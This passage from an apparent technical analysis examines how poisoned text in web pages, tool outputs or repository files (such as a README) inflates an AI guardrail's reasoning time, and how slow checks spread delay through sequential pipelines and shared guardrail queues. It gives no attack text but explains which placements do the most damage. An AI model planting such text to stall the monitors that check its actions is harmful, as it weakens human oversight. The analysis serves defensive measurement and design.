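end-to-end factor = (1 − *f*) + *fA* = 1 + *f*(*A* − 1)

Gu and colleagues give this formula for any pipeline whose stages run one after another, provided that nothing else changes.

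Suppose the briefing team's reader, analyst, writer and editor each work for 10 seconds, with a 5-second check between each agent and the next. The three checks take 15 of the 55 seconds in a normal run, so *f* is about 27%.

- If all three checks take 10 times as long, the run takes 40 + 150 = 190 seconds, a factor of 3.45.
- If one check takes 148 times as long and the other two are normal, the run takes 50 + 740 = 790 seconds, a factor of 14.4. Here *f* covers only the slow check, so it is about 9%.

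In the LangGraph experiment, poisoned tool output caused an average slowdown of about 10 times and a maximum of 148 times. One check at the maximum therefore adds more than five times as much delay as three checks at the average.

When *f* is small, a very large slowdown in one stage can produce a much smaller slowdown overall. Gu and colleagues cite an attack on the camera software of a self-driving car that slowed the object-tracking stage by an average factor of 453.8 but the whole camera pipeline by only 28.4. By the formula, tracking would normally take about 6% of the pipeline's time.

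A longer pipeline increases the delay in seconds but hardly changes the slowdown factor. With ten agents and nine checks, a normal run takes 145 seconds. If every check takes 10 times as long, the run takes 550 seconds. Compared with the shorter pipeline, the extra delay triples from 135 seconds to 405, while the factor rises only from 3.45 to 3.8.

The same formula gives the condition for missing a deadline *D*. The run is late if the end-to-end factor times *T* exceeds *D*, which means:

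*A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1) / *f*

If the user needs the briefing within two minutes, the run is late if all three checks take more than 5.3 times as long as usual, or if a single check takes more than 14 times as long. A tenfold slowdown would make the run late if it affected all three checks, but not if it affected only one. A sequential pipeline has no parallel branches with time to spare, so its only slack is the time between its normal finish and the deadline.

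### How much of a run is checking?

The share *f* differs greatly between systems. In *StepGuard* (2026), a small guardrail model tested on AgentDojo made 4.22 checks per task at about 0.6 seconds each, which came to 7.24% of the task time. In *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a guardrail that reviews every tool call took 1.57 seconds per step, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent. Its share was therefore about 30%, excluding the time tools take to run.

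Coding agents can spend much more of their time on checks. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) tested a guardrail that checks the operations a coding agent's tools request from the operating system. The guardrail raised the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds, so it accounted for about 44% of the total. AgentSentinel, a rival system in the same comparison, called a language model 63.7 times per task and added 356% to the running time, so it accounted for about 78% of the total.

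The last column of the table applies the formula to these shares.

| Guardrail | Share of running time | Whole run if this share takes 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | 7% | 1.7× |
| Safety Sentry | 30% | 3.7× |
| AgentBouncer | 44% | 5.0× |
| AgentSentinel | 78% | 8.0× |

These factors show how much the share matters but don't measure how vulnerable each guardrail is. None of the three papers tested text written to cause delay. The figure for AgentBouncer is probably too high, because its language model accounts for only about 25 of the 48 extra seconds. If only the model took 10 times as long, the whole run would take about 3.1 times as long. AgentBouncer also withholds tool outputs from the model, so a stranger's text could reach it only indirectly, for example through the agent's stated reason for an action.

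### The four-stage test

Zhou and colleagues report that the delay accumulates from check to check in their four-stage LangGraph pipeline, and that the run stops early if the guardrail blocks the poisoned material. A chart compares the pipeline's completion time with and without the attack, but the accompanying text doesn't give the times, divide the delay among the three checks, or say how many runs ended in a block. The experiment therefore supports the claim that delays add up, but it is little help in predicting how long another pipeline would take.

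The prediction is hard partly because *A* can change along the chain as agents rewrite the text. Each check then needs its own factor. If the first check in the briefing example took 10 times as long as usual, the second took 4 times as long and the third took its usual time, the checks would take 50, 20 and 5 seconds, and the whole run would take 115 seconds. Zhou and colleagues say that the texts they had prepared for rewriting kept lengthening the checks at every stage, but they don't give a factor for each stage.

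A typical run would probably be shorter than the 190 seconds in the example. The factor estimated earlier for poisoned agent messages was about 2.7, leaving out the largest result. If time rose in proportion to tokens, three checks at that factor would bring the run to about 80 seconds, roughly one and a half times the normal duration. The occasional runaway check matters much more, because one is enough to make the whole run take many minutes.

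### When a check blocks the work

An attacked run can look fast if a check blocks a message early. Suppose the first check in the briefing example takes 50 seconds and then blocks the reader's message. The run ends after 60 seconds, only five seconds longer than a normal run, but the user gets no briefing. Including such runs in an average completion time would understate the damage, so an experimenter would need to report halted runs separately. If the third check blocked the message instead, and all three checks took 50 seconds, the run would last 180 seconds.

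*Agentic-ZTA* (2026) reports times with and without an early stop, although nobody was trying to cause delay. In this system, several AI agents decide together whether to grant a request for network access. A request that passed both rounds of review took 134.32 seconds. Another took 80.41 seconds because the first round refused it and the system skipped the second. Each figure comes from a single request.

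Many agents continue after a block, which can make the run longer. In Anthropic's coding agent, the guardrail returns the reason for a refusal and the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops and asks the user, or ends the process if no user is present. With a similar limit in the briefing example, if each of the reader's three attempts took 10 seconds of work and a 50-second check, the team would lose three minutes before stopping.

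*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) measured how much delay this approach adds without an attack designed to cause it. Its guardrail gives the agent feedback, and the agent then revises its plan. The average time per step, including the guardrail's time and the agent's extra planning, rose from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds, even though most revised plans did not lead to repeated rounds of feedback. The largest increase was 24.17 seconds. Increases of that size usually occurred when the context was long and the agent had used all its permitted attempts.

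### Repeated checks within one task

A single agent also works in sequence, since each action follows the check on the previous one. Unlike in a pipeline, the poisoned text doesn't have to survive rewriting, because once the agent has read a file, the original wording can stay in its history for the rest of the task. A guardrail that receives the whole history processes the text again at every later check, so one document can slow down a dozen checks or more.

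Zhou and colleagues tested this with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, on software problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from public code projects. DeepSeek-V3.2 both chose the actions and rated their risk. A normal rating used about 84 reasoning tokens. The increase depended on which part of the project contained the poisoned text:

| Location of the text | Tokens, average | Tokens, maximum | Tasks above 3× |
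|---|---|---|---|
| README file | 25.9× | 36.3× | 3 of 3 |
| Configuration file | 11.9× | 20.7× | 2 of 3 |
| Code comment | 5.5× | 13.2× | 1 of 3 |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the large effect of the README, a software project's introductory file, partly to timing. The agent tends to read it early, so its text is present at all later checks. A comment inside one function matters mainly when the agent works on that function. The size of the test is unclear because the paper describes 20 tasks, but its results table counts tasks out of three. The averages may therefore rest on very few cases.

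The most striking figure from this test is that a poisoned README raises the total checking time for one task from about 138 seconds to over 59 minutes. It appears to be a projection and not a timed run, because simple multiplication reproduces both numbers:

15 actions × 9.2 seconds = 138 seconds

138 seconds × 25.9 = 3,574 seconds, or 59.6 minutes

The 15 is the low end of the typical 15 to 30 actions. With 30, the same calculation gives about two hours.

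This projection multiplies time by a factor for tokens, which would be accurate only if all of the 9.2 seconds grew with the length of the reasoning. But 84 tokens in 9.2 seconds is only about nine tokens per second, which suggests that some of the time goes to other things, such as reading the history or writing out the action. If half of the 9.2 seconds were fixed, the total would be about 31 minutes.

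In the web-agent test, time and token use rose by different factors. With GPT-4o-mini as the guardrail, time rose by a factor of 27.6 and tokens by 39.3. With DeepSeek-R1, time rose more than tokens, by a factor of 6.9 compared with 4.5. The actual time for the coding agent could therefore be well below or above an hour.

The projection also assumes that the attacked agent takes the same number of actions as usual. In the coding test, the poisoned text sometimes led the model to rate harmless actions as medium or high risk. If a system blocked those actions, it might stop early, or the agent might try other approaches and need more checks.

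In the same web-agent test, the guardrail spent 1,310.8 seconds (about 22 minutes) on the 15 steps of a checkout task in an online shop. Zhou and colleagues report this as 131 times the normal time, which implies a baseline of about 10 seconds for the whole task. At the test's average of 1.28 seconds per normal check, 10 seconds would cover only about eight checks. The attacked agent may therefore have taken more steps as well as waiting longer at each one, in which case the factor of 131 combines both effects.

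This guardrail had no memory of earlier steps, but it examined the current page each time, and the poisoned text was part of that page. A guardrail without memory can therefore process the same text repeatedly.

For desktop agents, Zhou and colleagues give a total delay of 24 to 36 minutes per task. This total is probably a projection too, because it matches 8 to 12 actions at 178.6 seconds each, the delay they measured when they forced the guardrail to keep writing.

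Newer coding agents may need many more actions than these projections assume. *CrossSWE* (2026) tested five models on tasks that require matching changes in two or more code repositories. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 32.9 steps and Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 29.2, but the other three averaged between 142 and 182. Task difficulty explains only part of the high step counts, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still needed 126.9 steps when the task required changes to just one repository, compared with 18.5 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

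Checking 150 actions in sequence at 9.2 seconds each takes 23 minutes without an attack. If poisoned text made every check 25.9 times as long, the total would be about ten hours. No one has shown that the same text would slow these newer models by that factor, and many systems don't check every action with a language model. In the test by Joos and Pradel, fixed rules and stored decisions handled nearly all of the 28,167 requests in an average task, leaving 7.8 for the model. The number of slow checks depends on how many actions reach the model and how many of those checks include the poisoned text.

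### Files that affect later sessions

A coding agent usually starts a new session with an empty history, which removes any poisoned text it read before. But if the text is in a project file, the agent may read it again, so restarting a slow agent would help only temporarily. Other developers on the project receive the same file, so their agents can slow down too.

Gu and colleagues distinguish poisoned inputs, which stop having an effect once someone withdraws them, from attacks that alter a model's training data or internal parameters, whose effects can last until someone repairs or retrains the model. A poisoned repository file is an input and leaves the model unchanged, but it may stay in place for months if nobody connects it with the delay. Deleting it protects new sessions that use the updated project. Older branches and separate copies may still contain it, and an agent that has already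 read it may keep the text in its history until the session ends.

The total delay depends on how many sessions read the file. If the 59-minute projection were right, each affected session would take about 57 minutes longer, and ten sessions would take more than nine hours longer in total. Developers can run their sessions at the same time, so none of them would necessarily wait nine hours. Zhou and colleagues attribute this persistence to storing the text in a repository, but they report no timings from later sessions. Running several fresh sessions on the same project would show how often agents reread the file and whether the delay stays as large.

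## Why do other agents wait when workers under a supervisor share one guardrail?

Other agents wait because the shared guardrail has to finish a long check before it can start theirs, a problem called head-of-line blocking. This can lead to throughput starvation, in which the other workers get less done because one request uses up the shared capacity.

### Four workers in one queue

Suppose the supervisor in the briefing example has four workers. The reader opens the web document, and the other three search company filings, check the directors' names and look up court records. They submit their guardrail checks ten seconds apart. A guardrail check normally takes five seconds, so usually no worker waits. The table shows what happens if the reader's check takes 730 seconds.

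| Worker | Submits check | Check starts | Gets verdict | Time in queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 0 s | 0 s | 730 s | 0 s |
| Filings | 10 s | 730 s | 735 s | 720 s |
| Directors | 20 s | 735 s | 740 s | 715 s |
| Court records | 30 s | 740 s | 745 s | 710 s |

The filings worker's own check still takes five seconds, but the worker waits 725 seconds for the verdict, 145 times as long as usual. The reader is the only worker that doesn't queue. With a more typical tenfold slowdown, the reader's check would take 50 seconds and the others would queue for 40, 35 and 30 seconds.

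The order of the checks also affects when the other workers have to wait. If the reader had submitted its check last, the other three would have received their first verdicts on time and been delayed on their next ones.

Ordinary requests also get delayed behind slow ones. *Clairvoyant* (Sundaresan, 2026) studied language-model servers that handle requests one at a time, in order of arrival, which is common on local machines with little memory. On one such machine, short requests took about 2 seconds on average and long ones about 30. When Sundaresan let the requests that looked short go first, their median latency fell by 70 to 76% under the heaviest queueing, so most of their original delay came from waiting behind other requests. The server can't easily set a long request aside because, Sundaresan notes, interrupting it would mean discarding the model's stored intermediate state and starting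 again.

Head-of-line blocking doesn't always delay the supervisor's final result by much, because a supervisor that needs all four reports has to wait for the reader anyway. The delay is greater when the other workers still have a lot to do. Suppose each of them needs another 400 seconds of work and checking after the verdict in the table. With separate guardrails, they would finish within about 435 seconds, and the job would finish at 730 seconds, when the reader's check ends. With one guardrail, the last worker would finish after about 1,145 seconds, so the job would take 19 minutes instead of 12.

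### What the supervisor experiment found

Zhou and colleagues report three results from their test of a supervisor with four workers:

- The poisoned worker consumed more than 12 minutes of guardrail time.
- Throughput fell by 23.3%.
- The benign workers waited 113 to 146 seconds.

The waiting times are the best evidence that the delay spread, because the workers that waited had no poisoned text of their own. The other two figures are harder to interpret.

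The queue was part of the experiment's design. The guardrail's model, Qwen3.5-Flash, is a hosted service, and such services normally handle many requests at once, so the rule that workers had to take turns presumably came from the software around the model. The experiment shows what happens under that rule, but not how many real systems have it. The delay can be much smaller on a server that processes requests together. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026), long requests raised other users' wait for a first token by only about 3 to 5.7%.

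### Whose throughput fell by 23.3%?

If four workers normally produce equal amounts of work and one stops completely, total output falls by 25%. A fall of 23.3% could therefore occur even if the other three workers carried on as before.

The table gives four possibilities, with each worker's output as a share of its normal level.

| What happens | Poisoned worker | Each of the other three | Fall in total output |
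|---|---|---|---|
| Only the poisoned worker stops | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| Only the poisoned worker slows down | 7% | 100% | 23.3% |
| All four slow down equally | 77% | 77% | 23.3% |
| The poisoned worker stops and the others slow down | 0% | 77% | 42.5% |

The second and third rows have the same total, but only the third involves harm to the other workers. If 23.3% is the fall in total output, we can't use it to tell the two rows apart.

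When they discuss defences, Zhou and colleagues say the benign agents' throughput fell by 23.3%. On that reading, the other workers lost almost a quarter of their output and the total fell by more. If the poisoned worker stopped completely, the total fell as shown in the last row. But in their main account of the experiment, they report only a fall in throughput, without saying which agents it covers. They don't define throughput there either, and it could mean completed tasks, approved messages or something else per minute.

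The waiting times are at least compatible with the reading that the benign agents lost 23.3% of their throughput. A worker with 23.3% lower throughput takes about 30% longer to complete the same tasks. If the extra time was 113 to 146 seconds, the normal run would have lasted roughly six to eight minutes. If the worker had instead waited the full 730 seconds, the normal run would have lasted about 40 minutes.

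### Why were the waits so much shorter than 12 minutes?

In the worked example, a 730-second check keeps the other workers in the queue for about 12 minutes, but the benign workers in the experiment waited about two minutes. Zhou and colleagues don't explain the difference, which could have several causes.

One possibility is that the 12 minutes was the total for several checks. Five or six checks of about 130 seconds each would add up to roughly 12 minutes, and a benign worker that got its turn between them would wait for only one at a time. However, the slowest single check in the LangGraph experiment took 730.8 seconds, also just over 12 minutes, so the figure may well refer to that check.

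The guardrail may also have stopped the poisoned check early. In their discussion of defences, Zhou and colleagues describe the benign agents as waiting on a "truncated" guardrail call. The longest checks in the experiment generated about 112 tokens per second, so a check would reach a limit of 16,384 tokens in about 146 seconds, which matches the longest reported wait. 16,384 is a typical software limit, but the match could be a coincidence. "Truncated" could equally describe a check that ran for 12 minutes and stopped at the much higher limit of about 82,000 tokens.

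Another possibility is that the reported waits are averages. A worker that waited 720 seconds (12 minutes) for one check and hardly at all for five others would have an average wait of about 120 seconds, which would hide the long delay.

It seems less likely that the benign workers joined the queue late. To wait only 113 to 146 seconds behind a 730-second check, all three would have had to submit their own checks about ten minutes after that check began, and within about half a minute of one another.

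### Measurements that would settle it

A log of every check would answer most of these questions if it recorded which worker submitted the check and when, when the check started and finished, how many tokens it used, and whether it ended with a verdict or at a limit. The log would show whether the 12 minutes was one check or several, and whether the waits were averages.

The throughput figure needs a separate count of completed tasks for each worker, over the same length of time with and without the poisoned text, because the delay to the attacker's own request doesn't measure the effect on other workers. For any shared resource, Gu and colleagues likewise recommend measuring the delay to benign users and the useful work they complete, and comparing both with a matching workload that contains no attack.

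Measuring the damage takes both waiting times and completed work, because each can miss part of it. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) reports both for a server on which one user's request almost stopped everyone else's work. The delay figures covered only the few requests that still made progress, while throughput also reflected the requests that were starved. Similarly, the average wait in a team of agents may leave out a worker whose check never finishes.

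Starvation can also occur without head-of-line blocking, as it did on that server. The harmful request made the server's control software do more work at every generation step, which slowed all requests even though the others were not queueing behind it in the usual sense. A fall in throughput alone therefore doesn't identify the cause.

Two additional runs would isolate the effect of sharing a guardrail. In the first, the poisoned reader would have its own guardrail and the three benign workers would share another. In the second, all four would share one, as in the original experiment. If the benign workers completed fewer tasks in the second run, the shared queue would be the likely reason. Repeating both runs would show how much of the difference is chance.

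### How rare long checks dominate the average wait

A guardrail may serve far more than four workers. A company might use the same one for hundreds of agents that have nothing to do with one another. Queueing theory gives a formula for the average wait in that case, called the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula:

mean wait = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- λ (lambda) is the average number of checks that arrive per second.
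- *S* is the time one check takes, which varies from check to check.
- E[*S*] is the average of *S*, and E[*S*²] is the average of its square.
- ρ (rho) equals λE[*S*], the share of the time that the guardrail is busy.

The wait is the time before a check starts, excluding the check itself. The formula assumes that one guardrail handles checks in the order they arrive, and that checks arrive at random and independently of one another (a Poisson process). ρ must be below 1, because otherwise work arrives faster than the guardrail can do it and the queue keeps growing.

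*Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers* (Ozbas and Bastopcu, 2026) applies this formula to a single language-model server to decide how many reasoning tokens each type of question should get. More reasoning can improve an answer, but it also makes the questions queued behind it wait longer. In the paper's model, the server enforces the chosen number of tokens exactly. With a poisoned input, the attacker influences that number and therefore *S*.

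Long checks add so much delay because the wait depends on the square of a check's length. A check that is twice as long is twice as likely to be running when another check arrives, and on average it has twice as much time left to run, so it contributes four times as much to the wait. A 730-second check is 146 times as long as a five-second one, so it contributes 146², or about 21,000, times as much to E[*S*²]. The factor 1 − ρ accounts for the checks that are already waiting, whose effect grows as the guardrail nears full capacity.

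Suppose one check arrives every ten seconds on average, so λ is 0.1. If every check takes five seconds, the guardrail is busy half the time:

mean wait = 0.1 × 25 / (2 × 0.5) = 2.5 seconds

Now suppose that one check in a thousand takes 730 seconds. E[*S*] rises only from 5 to 5.725 seconds, but E[*S*²] rises from 25 to about 558:

mean wait = 0.1 × 558 / (2 × 0.4275) ≈ 65 seconds

Here are the results for other shares of long checks.

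| Checks that take 730 seconds | Guardrail capacity needed | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2.5 s |
| 1 in 1,000 | 57% | 65 s |
| 1 in 500 | 65% | 2.6 min |
| 1 in 200 | 86% | 16 min |
| 1 in 100 | 123% | Grows without limit |

If one check in a thousand is poisoned, a poisoned check arrives about every 2.8 hours at this rate. The guardrail is still idle more than 40% of the time, but the average wait is 26 times as long as before. An operator who monitored only how busy the guardrail was would probably see nothing wrong.

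The first question in Harchol-Balter and Scully's *The most common queueing theory questions asked by computer systems practitioners* is why delays are high when a system is mostly idle. They answer that short jobs "inherit" the delays of the long ones ahead of them. They measure the variation in job length as the variance divided by the square of the mean, which is about 16 in the example with one long check in a thousand. They cite a study of Google's computing clusters in which it was 23,000, so the variation in the example is not unusually large for a computer system.

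The average wait is 65 seconds, but a typical check waits much less. During a 730-second check, about 73 other checks arrive. The guardrail then needs about another 730 seconds to catch up, because new checks keep arriving while it works through the queue. One long check therefore delays about 146 others by an average of about six minutes. Most of the remaining checks wait only a few seconds. The long delays would barely show in the median wait but would be clear in the longest 5 or 10% of waits.

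The real average wait could be higher if poisoned checks arrive together, as they would when several agents receive the same document. If the same number of 730-second checks arrived in groups of three, an ordinary check would wait about 190 seconds on average instead of 65. The groups would arrive less often than single checks, but each would occupy the guardrail for more than half an hour.

Gu and colleagues' GateDrain attack shows how sensitive a shared queue can be to extra work when it is near full capacity. The attack targets devices that classify easy images themselves and send difficult ones to a shared cloud service. Altered images made the devices send 2.16 times as much work to the cloud, and the slowest 1% of benign requests then took 2.26 to 12.8 times as long, depending on how requests arrived. Because GateDrain adds more requests rather than longer ones, it is evidence about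 overloaded queues in general, not guardrails in particular.

### Why a team of four behaves differently

The formula doesn't fit a team of four workers that each wait for a verdict before doing anything else. A blocked worker submits no more checks, so at most three checks can queue behind the reader's. In a service with many independent agents, new checks keep arriving however long the queue is.

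Queueing theorists call the service with independent arrivals an open system and the team of four a closed one. In *Open Versus Closed*, Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter (2006) compared the two using web servers, a shop database and simulations. When the server was equally busy in both, the average response time could be ten or more times as long in the open system. Variation in job length also affected response times much less in the closed system, because fewer short jobs could get stuck behind a long one.

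To compare the two for a guardrail, suppose the four workers each spend 35 seconds working and then five seconds on a check. Together they submit about one check every ten seconds, as in the earlier example. One check in a thousand again takes 730 seconds.

| Effect of one 730-second check | Many independent agents | Team of four |
|---|---|---|
| Other checks delayed | About 146 | 3 |
| Average delay to each of them | About 6 min | About 12 min |
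| Increase in mean wait over all checks | About 63 s | About 2 s |

The average wait in the team hardly changes, even though each benign worker loses about 12 minutes. The three would normally complete about 55 checks in that time. While blocked, they never submit most of those checks, so the waiting times don't include the lost work. The loss lowers throughput instead, so starvation is the more useful measure for a small team.

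Many real systems fall between open and closed. New tasks may arrive independently while the agent on each task makes one check after another. Schroeder and colleagues call this a partly open system. As a rule of thumb, they found that it behaves like an open system when each visitor makes about five requests or fewer, and like a closed one when each makes ten or more. The upper threshold can rise to about 20 when job lengths vary widely. By this rule, a pipeline that needs three checks per task would behave like an open system, while a coding agent that needs 30 would be closer to a closed one.

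A system with many agents isn't necessarily open. In simulations by Schroeder and colleagues, a closed system with 1,000 users still had much shorter response times than an open one when job lengths varied widely. They also cite a proof that the open model gives an upper limit on the closed system's average response time when the server takes jobs in order. For a fixed group of agents, the 65 seconds in the example is therefore better treated as a pessimistic estimate than a prediction.

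This affects how operators test a guardrail before using it. *LLMRunner* (Upadhyaya and Mishra, 2026) notes that most performance tests for language-model servers send requests at a set rate without waiting for the answers. Such a test imitates an open system, so it could greatly overestimate the queue behind a slow check in a small team. It also would not show how much work the blocked workers left undone.

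The harm to a small team is much greater if the poisoned text stays in the reader's history and slows all its later checks. Unless the operator gives the reader separate capacity or schedules the checks more fairly, the other three workers can run checks only during the 35 seconds the reader works between its own. That is just long enough for one check each, so each of them completes one check per long check by the reader, instead of one every 40 seconds. Their output falls by about 95% if the reader's checks take 730 seconds each, and by about 76% if they take 130 seconds.

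Both figures are far above the 23.3% in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. Their workers may have spent much longer between checks than the 35 seconds assumed here, or the poisoned text may have slowed only a few of the reader's checks.

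## Does a server that processes many requests at once prevent the blocking?

Processing many requests at once usually prevents the blocking, if the server has spare capacity and all the agents can reach it at the same time. Most modern language-model servers work this way, so a short check doesn't have to wait for a long one to finish. This is the main objection to the starvation result, because the workers in the supervisor experiment had to take turns. But the protection weakens as the server approaches capacity, and it doesn't help if another part of the system lets only one check through at a time.

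### How continuous batching works

A single request uses only a small part of an accelerator, the chip that runs the model. Kossmann, Fontaine and colleagues (2024), in *Is the GPU Half-Empty or Half-Full?*, explain that the chip spends most of its time loading the model's parameters from memory when few requests are running. If several requests share a pass through the model, the chip loads the parameters once for all of them.

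Older servers used static batching, which starts a group of requests together and admits no new ones until the longest has finished. A 730-second check would hold up every other check in its group. Continuous batching avoids this by letting requests join and leave after any token:

1. A new request enters a waiting queue. The server admits it if there is a free slot (a place in the batch) and enough memory.
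2. The server reads the request's prompt and stores intermediate results in the KV cache, so that the model doesn't have to process the same text again for every new token.
3. In each pass, every running request gets one more token, and its KV cache grows.
4. A finished request leaves at once, and the next request in the queue can take its slot before the following pass.

Suppose the briefing team's guardrail runs on a server with 16 slots. The filings worker submits its five-second check ten seconds after the reader's, joins the batch immediately and gets its verdict after about 700 passes. The reader's check still has about 80,000 tokens left by then, but no other agent is waiting for it.

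### How much did long requests delay other users?

*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* tested this on vLLM, a widely used open-source server for language models. The researchers ran Qwen3-8B on one accelerator with a batch size of 16, and mixed ordinary requests with others written to produce very long outputs. When the long requests made up 50 to 75% of the total, ordinary users waited only 3 to 5.7% longer for their first token. Each later token took about 5 milliseconds (roughly 7%) longer.

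The small slowdown per token comes from the KV cache. In every pass the chip reads the cache of each running request, and long outputs give it more to read. When the researchers timed the chip's individual operations, the one that reads the cache slowed down as the cache filled, while the others took about the same time.

They conclude that an attack that only lengthens outputs mostly slows its own request. In the briefing example, the reader would still wait 12 minutes, but the other three workers would hardly slow down.

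### One slot or sixteen

The paper also gives a limit on how much longer, on average, an ordinary request waits for its first token because of one long request:

added wait ≤ *T* / *B*

Here *T* is the time the server needs to read the long request's prompt, and *B* is the number of slots. The formula doesn't include the length of the long request's output. With 16 slots and a prompt that takes 100 milliseconds to read, the added wait is at most 6.25 milliseconds.

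The limit applies only if the server is not short of memory and its utilisation ρ (the share of its capacity in use) is below 1 − 1/*B*. The long request occupies one slot, so the remaining *B* − 1 must be enough to handle all the other requests. With 16 slots, ρ must be below 93.75%. With one slot, ρ would have to be below zero, which is impossible, so the limit does not apply to a guardrail that takes one check at a time.

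Zhou and colleagues used that kind of guardrail in their supervisor test. The access rule caused the blocking in that test, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Here is the example from the previous section again, with one slot and with 16. The last column allows for each token taking up to 7% longer.

| Worker | Time to verdict, one slot | Time to verdict, 16 slots |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | 730 s | About 730 s |
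| Filings | 725 s | 5 to 5.4 s |
| Directors | 720 s | 5 to 5.4 s |
| Court records | 715 s | 5 to 5.4 s |

Four slots would work just as well here, because four workers that each wait for a verdict never have more than four checks running at once. A guardrail that serves hundreds of agents needs more slots.

For a busy server of that kind, the paper's limit looks too optimistic. Its derivation is approximate, and the condition on ρ only ensures that the remaining slots can keep up with the work, so the queue can still be long. The next table treats 16 slots as 16 separate servers, with checks that arrive at random and take five seconds on average. It uses the Erlang C formula, a standard result for queues with several servers, and so assumes that the checks' durations follow an exponential distribution.

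| Utilisation from normal checks | Mean wait for a slot | Mean wait if a long check holds one slot |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 ms | 14 ms |
| 75% | 0.26 s | 0.53 s |
| 90% | 1.8 s | 6.9 s |
| 95% | 4.9 s | Grows until the long check ends |

At 90%, the paper's condition holds, yet the wait rises by about five seconds instead of a few milliseconds. These figures are long-run averages. A queue takes time to build up, so a single 12-minute check would cause only part of that increase. At 50%, the objection to the starvation result is clearly right.

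### First token or whole verdict

Time to first token is a natural measure for a chatbot, because the user can start reading at once. An agent has to wait for the guardrail's verdict, which came at the end of the guardrail's output in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. A normal check in that experiment used roughly 710 tokens. At 5 extra milliseconds per token, the verdict would arrive about 3.6 seconds later, even though the first token would be only a few milliseconds late.

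This slowdown is still only about 7%, so it doesn't support the starvation result for a server with spare capacity. The difference matters much more when memory runs short.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guardrail that gives its verdict in a single token. Its median time stayed between 19 and 25 milliseconds as the load rose from 5 to 50 requests per second, and nine out of ten checks finished within about 61 milliseconds. The guardrail writes no analysis that a poisoned input could prolong, so one check is unlikely to delay another in this way.

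### When slots or memory run out

Batching lets short checks finish before a long one, but the server still has to do all the work. Suppose normal five-second checks keep half of 16 slots busy, which means that 1.6 checks arrive per second. If one check in a thousand takes 730 seconds instead, long checks occupy 1.2 slots on average, which the server can easily handle. If one in a hundred does, long checks need nearly 12 slots, bringing the total with normal checks to 19.6 slots, or 123% of capacity.

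That is the same percentage as for the single guardrail in the previous section. Rare long checks do far less harm with 16 slots than with one, but the queue starts to grow without limit at the same point.

Memory can run out before the slots do. According to Kossmann and colleagues, the KV cache of Llama-3 70B takes up 2.7 GB for 8,192 tokens. At that rate, a check of 82,000 tokens would need about 27 GB. *Vesta* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure for Tencent's Hy3 model, 10 GB for a 64,000-token request. The same check would then need about 13 GB. The largest accelerators of a few years ago had 80 GB of memory, which also has to hold the model's parameters.

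The server can't reserve the right amount of memory for a request because the length of the output isn't known in advance. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) notes that a request that fits when admitted may no longer fit several tokens later. The server then has to evict a running request, discard its KV cache and start it again later. The vLLM documentation, in *Optimization and Tuning*, describes the same behaviour and warns that it can slow requests down.

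*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* explains that vLLM typically evicts the most recently admitted request first. A short check that has just started may therefore be evicted while one that has run for ten minutes continues.

Requests can also get stuck in the waiting queue. Under vLLM's first-come-first-served rule, a request at the front that needs more memory than is free blocks every request behind it, including those small enough to fit. This head-of-line blocking happens even with continuous batching, and it lasts until enough memory becomes free or the front request leaves the queue.

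The paper's main experiment, again with Qwen3-8B, shows that the result depends heavily on memory. Engorgio and LoopLLM are existing methods of making a model produce long outputs. The times are for ordinary users' requests, 99% of which had a shorter wait than the 99th percentile.

| Requests on the server | Evictions | First token, mean | First token, 99th percentile | Each later token, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
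| Ordinary only | 0 | 0.15 s | 0.27 s | 35 ms |
| Ordinary and Engorgio | 0 | 0.12 s | 0.24 s | 48 ms |
| Ordinary and LoopLLM | 1,104 | 1.80 s | 58 s | 114 ms |

Long requests didn't delay the first token when there were no evictions. With evictions, the average wait was 12 times as long, and a few users waited about a minute. LoopLLM had almost no effect in the test with 16 slots, so the same long requests can disrupt one server and barely affect another.

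The last column matters most for an agent. A check of 710 tokens takes about 25 seconds at 35 milliseconds per token and about 81 seconds at 114 milliseconds. The verdict would arrive almost a minute later, although the average wait for a first token grew by less than two seconds. This assumes that a check would slow down as much as the ordinary requests in the experiment.

Evictions can happen without an attacker. In the mathematical model in *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving*, evictions can cut a fully loaded server's throughput by almost half if all requests have similar lengths, because the requests' memory use then peaks at the same time. The loss is that large only when outputs are long compared with prompts. A guardrail normally reads a long history and writes a short analysis, so its loss would probably be smaller.

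### Why spare capacity matters

Adding the same amount of work costs little on a quiet server and a lot on a nearly full one. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *GateDrain*, measured this with the attack mentioned in the previous section, which made each affected device send 2.16 times as much work to the cloud. Here is what happened to benign requests as the attacker controlled a larger share of the traffic:

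| Attacker's share of traffic | Cloud utilisation | Benign delay, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 165 ms |
| 40% | 93% | 834 ms |
| 50% | 100% | 1,738 ms |

In the last row, only half the traffic carried extra work, so total demand rose by about 59% rather than 116%. That increase made the delay more than ten times as long. With even more attack traffic, the delay levelled off at about 1,757 milliseconds because the queue held at most 64 requests and the system turned the rest away. A full queue of 64 requests, at 27.4 milliseconds each, takes 1,754 milliseconds to process.

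The slowdown ranged from 2.26 to 12.8 times, mainly because the normal delay varied from 133 milliseconds when requests were spread out to 757 milliseconds when they all came at once. The delay under attack was nearly the same in every case, at 1.64 to 1.74 seconds. The system with the smallest slowdown was already the slowest without the attack, so its lower factor doesn't mean it withstood the attack better.

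The queue in this experiment was simulated from measured processing times, and the cloud model handled one image at a time, so the exact factors wouldn't carry over to a guardrail, though the general pattern should. The table for 16 slots shows a milder version of that pattern.

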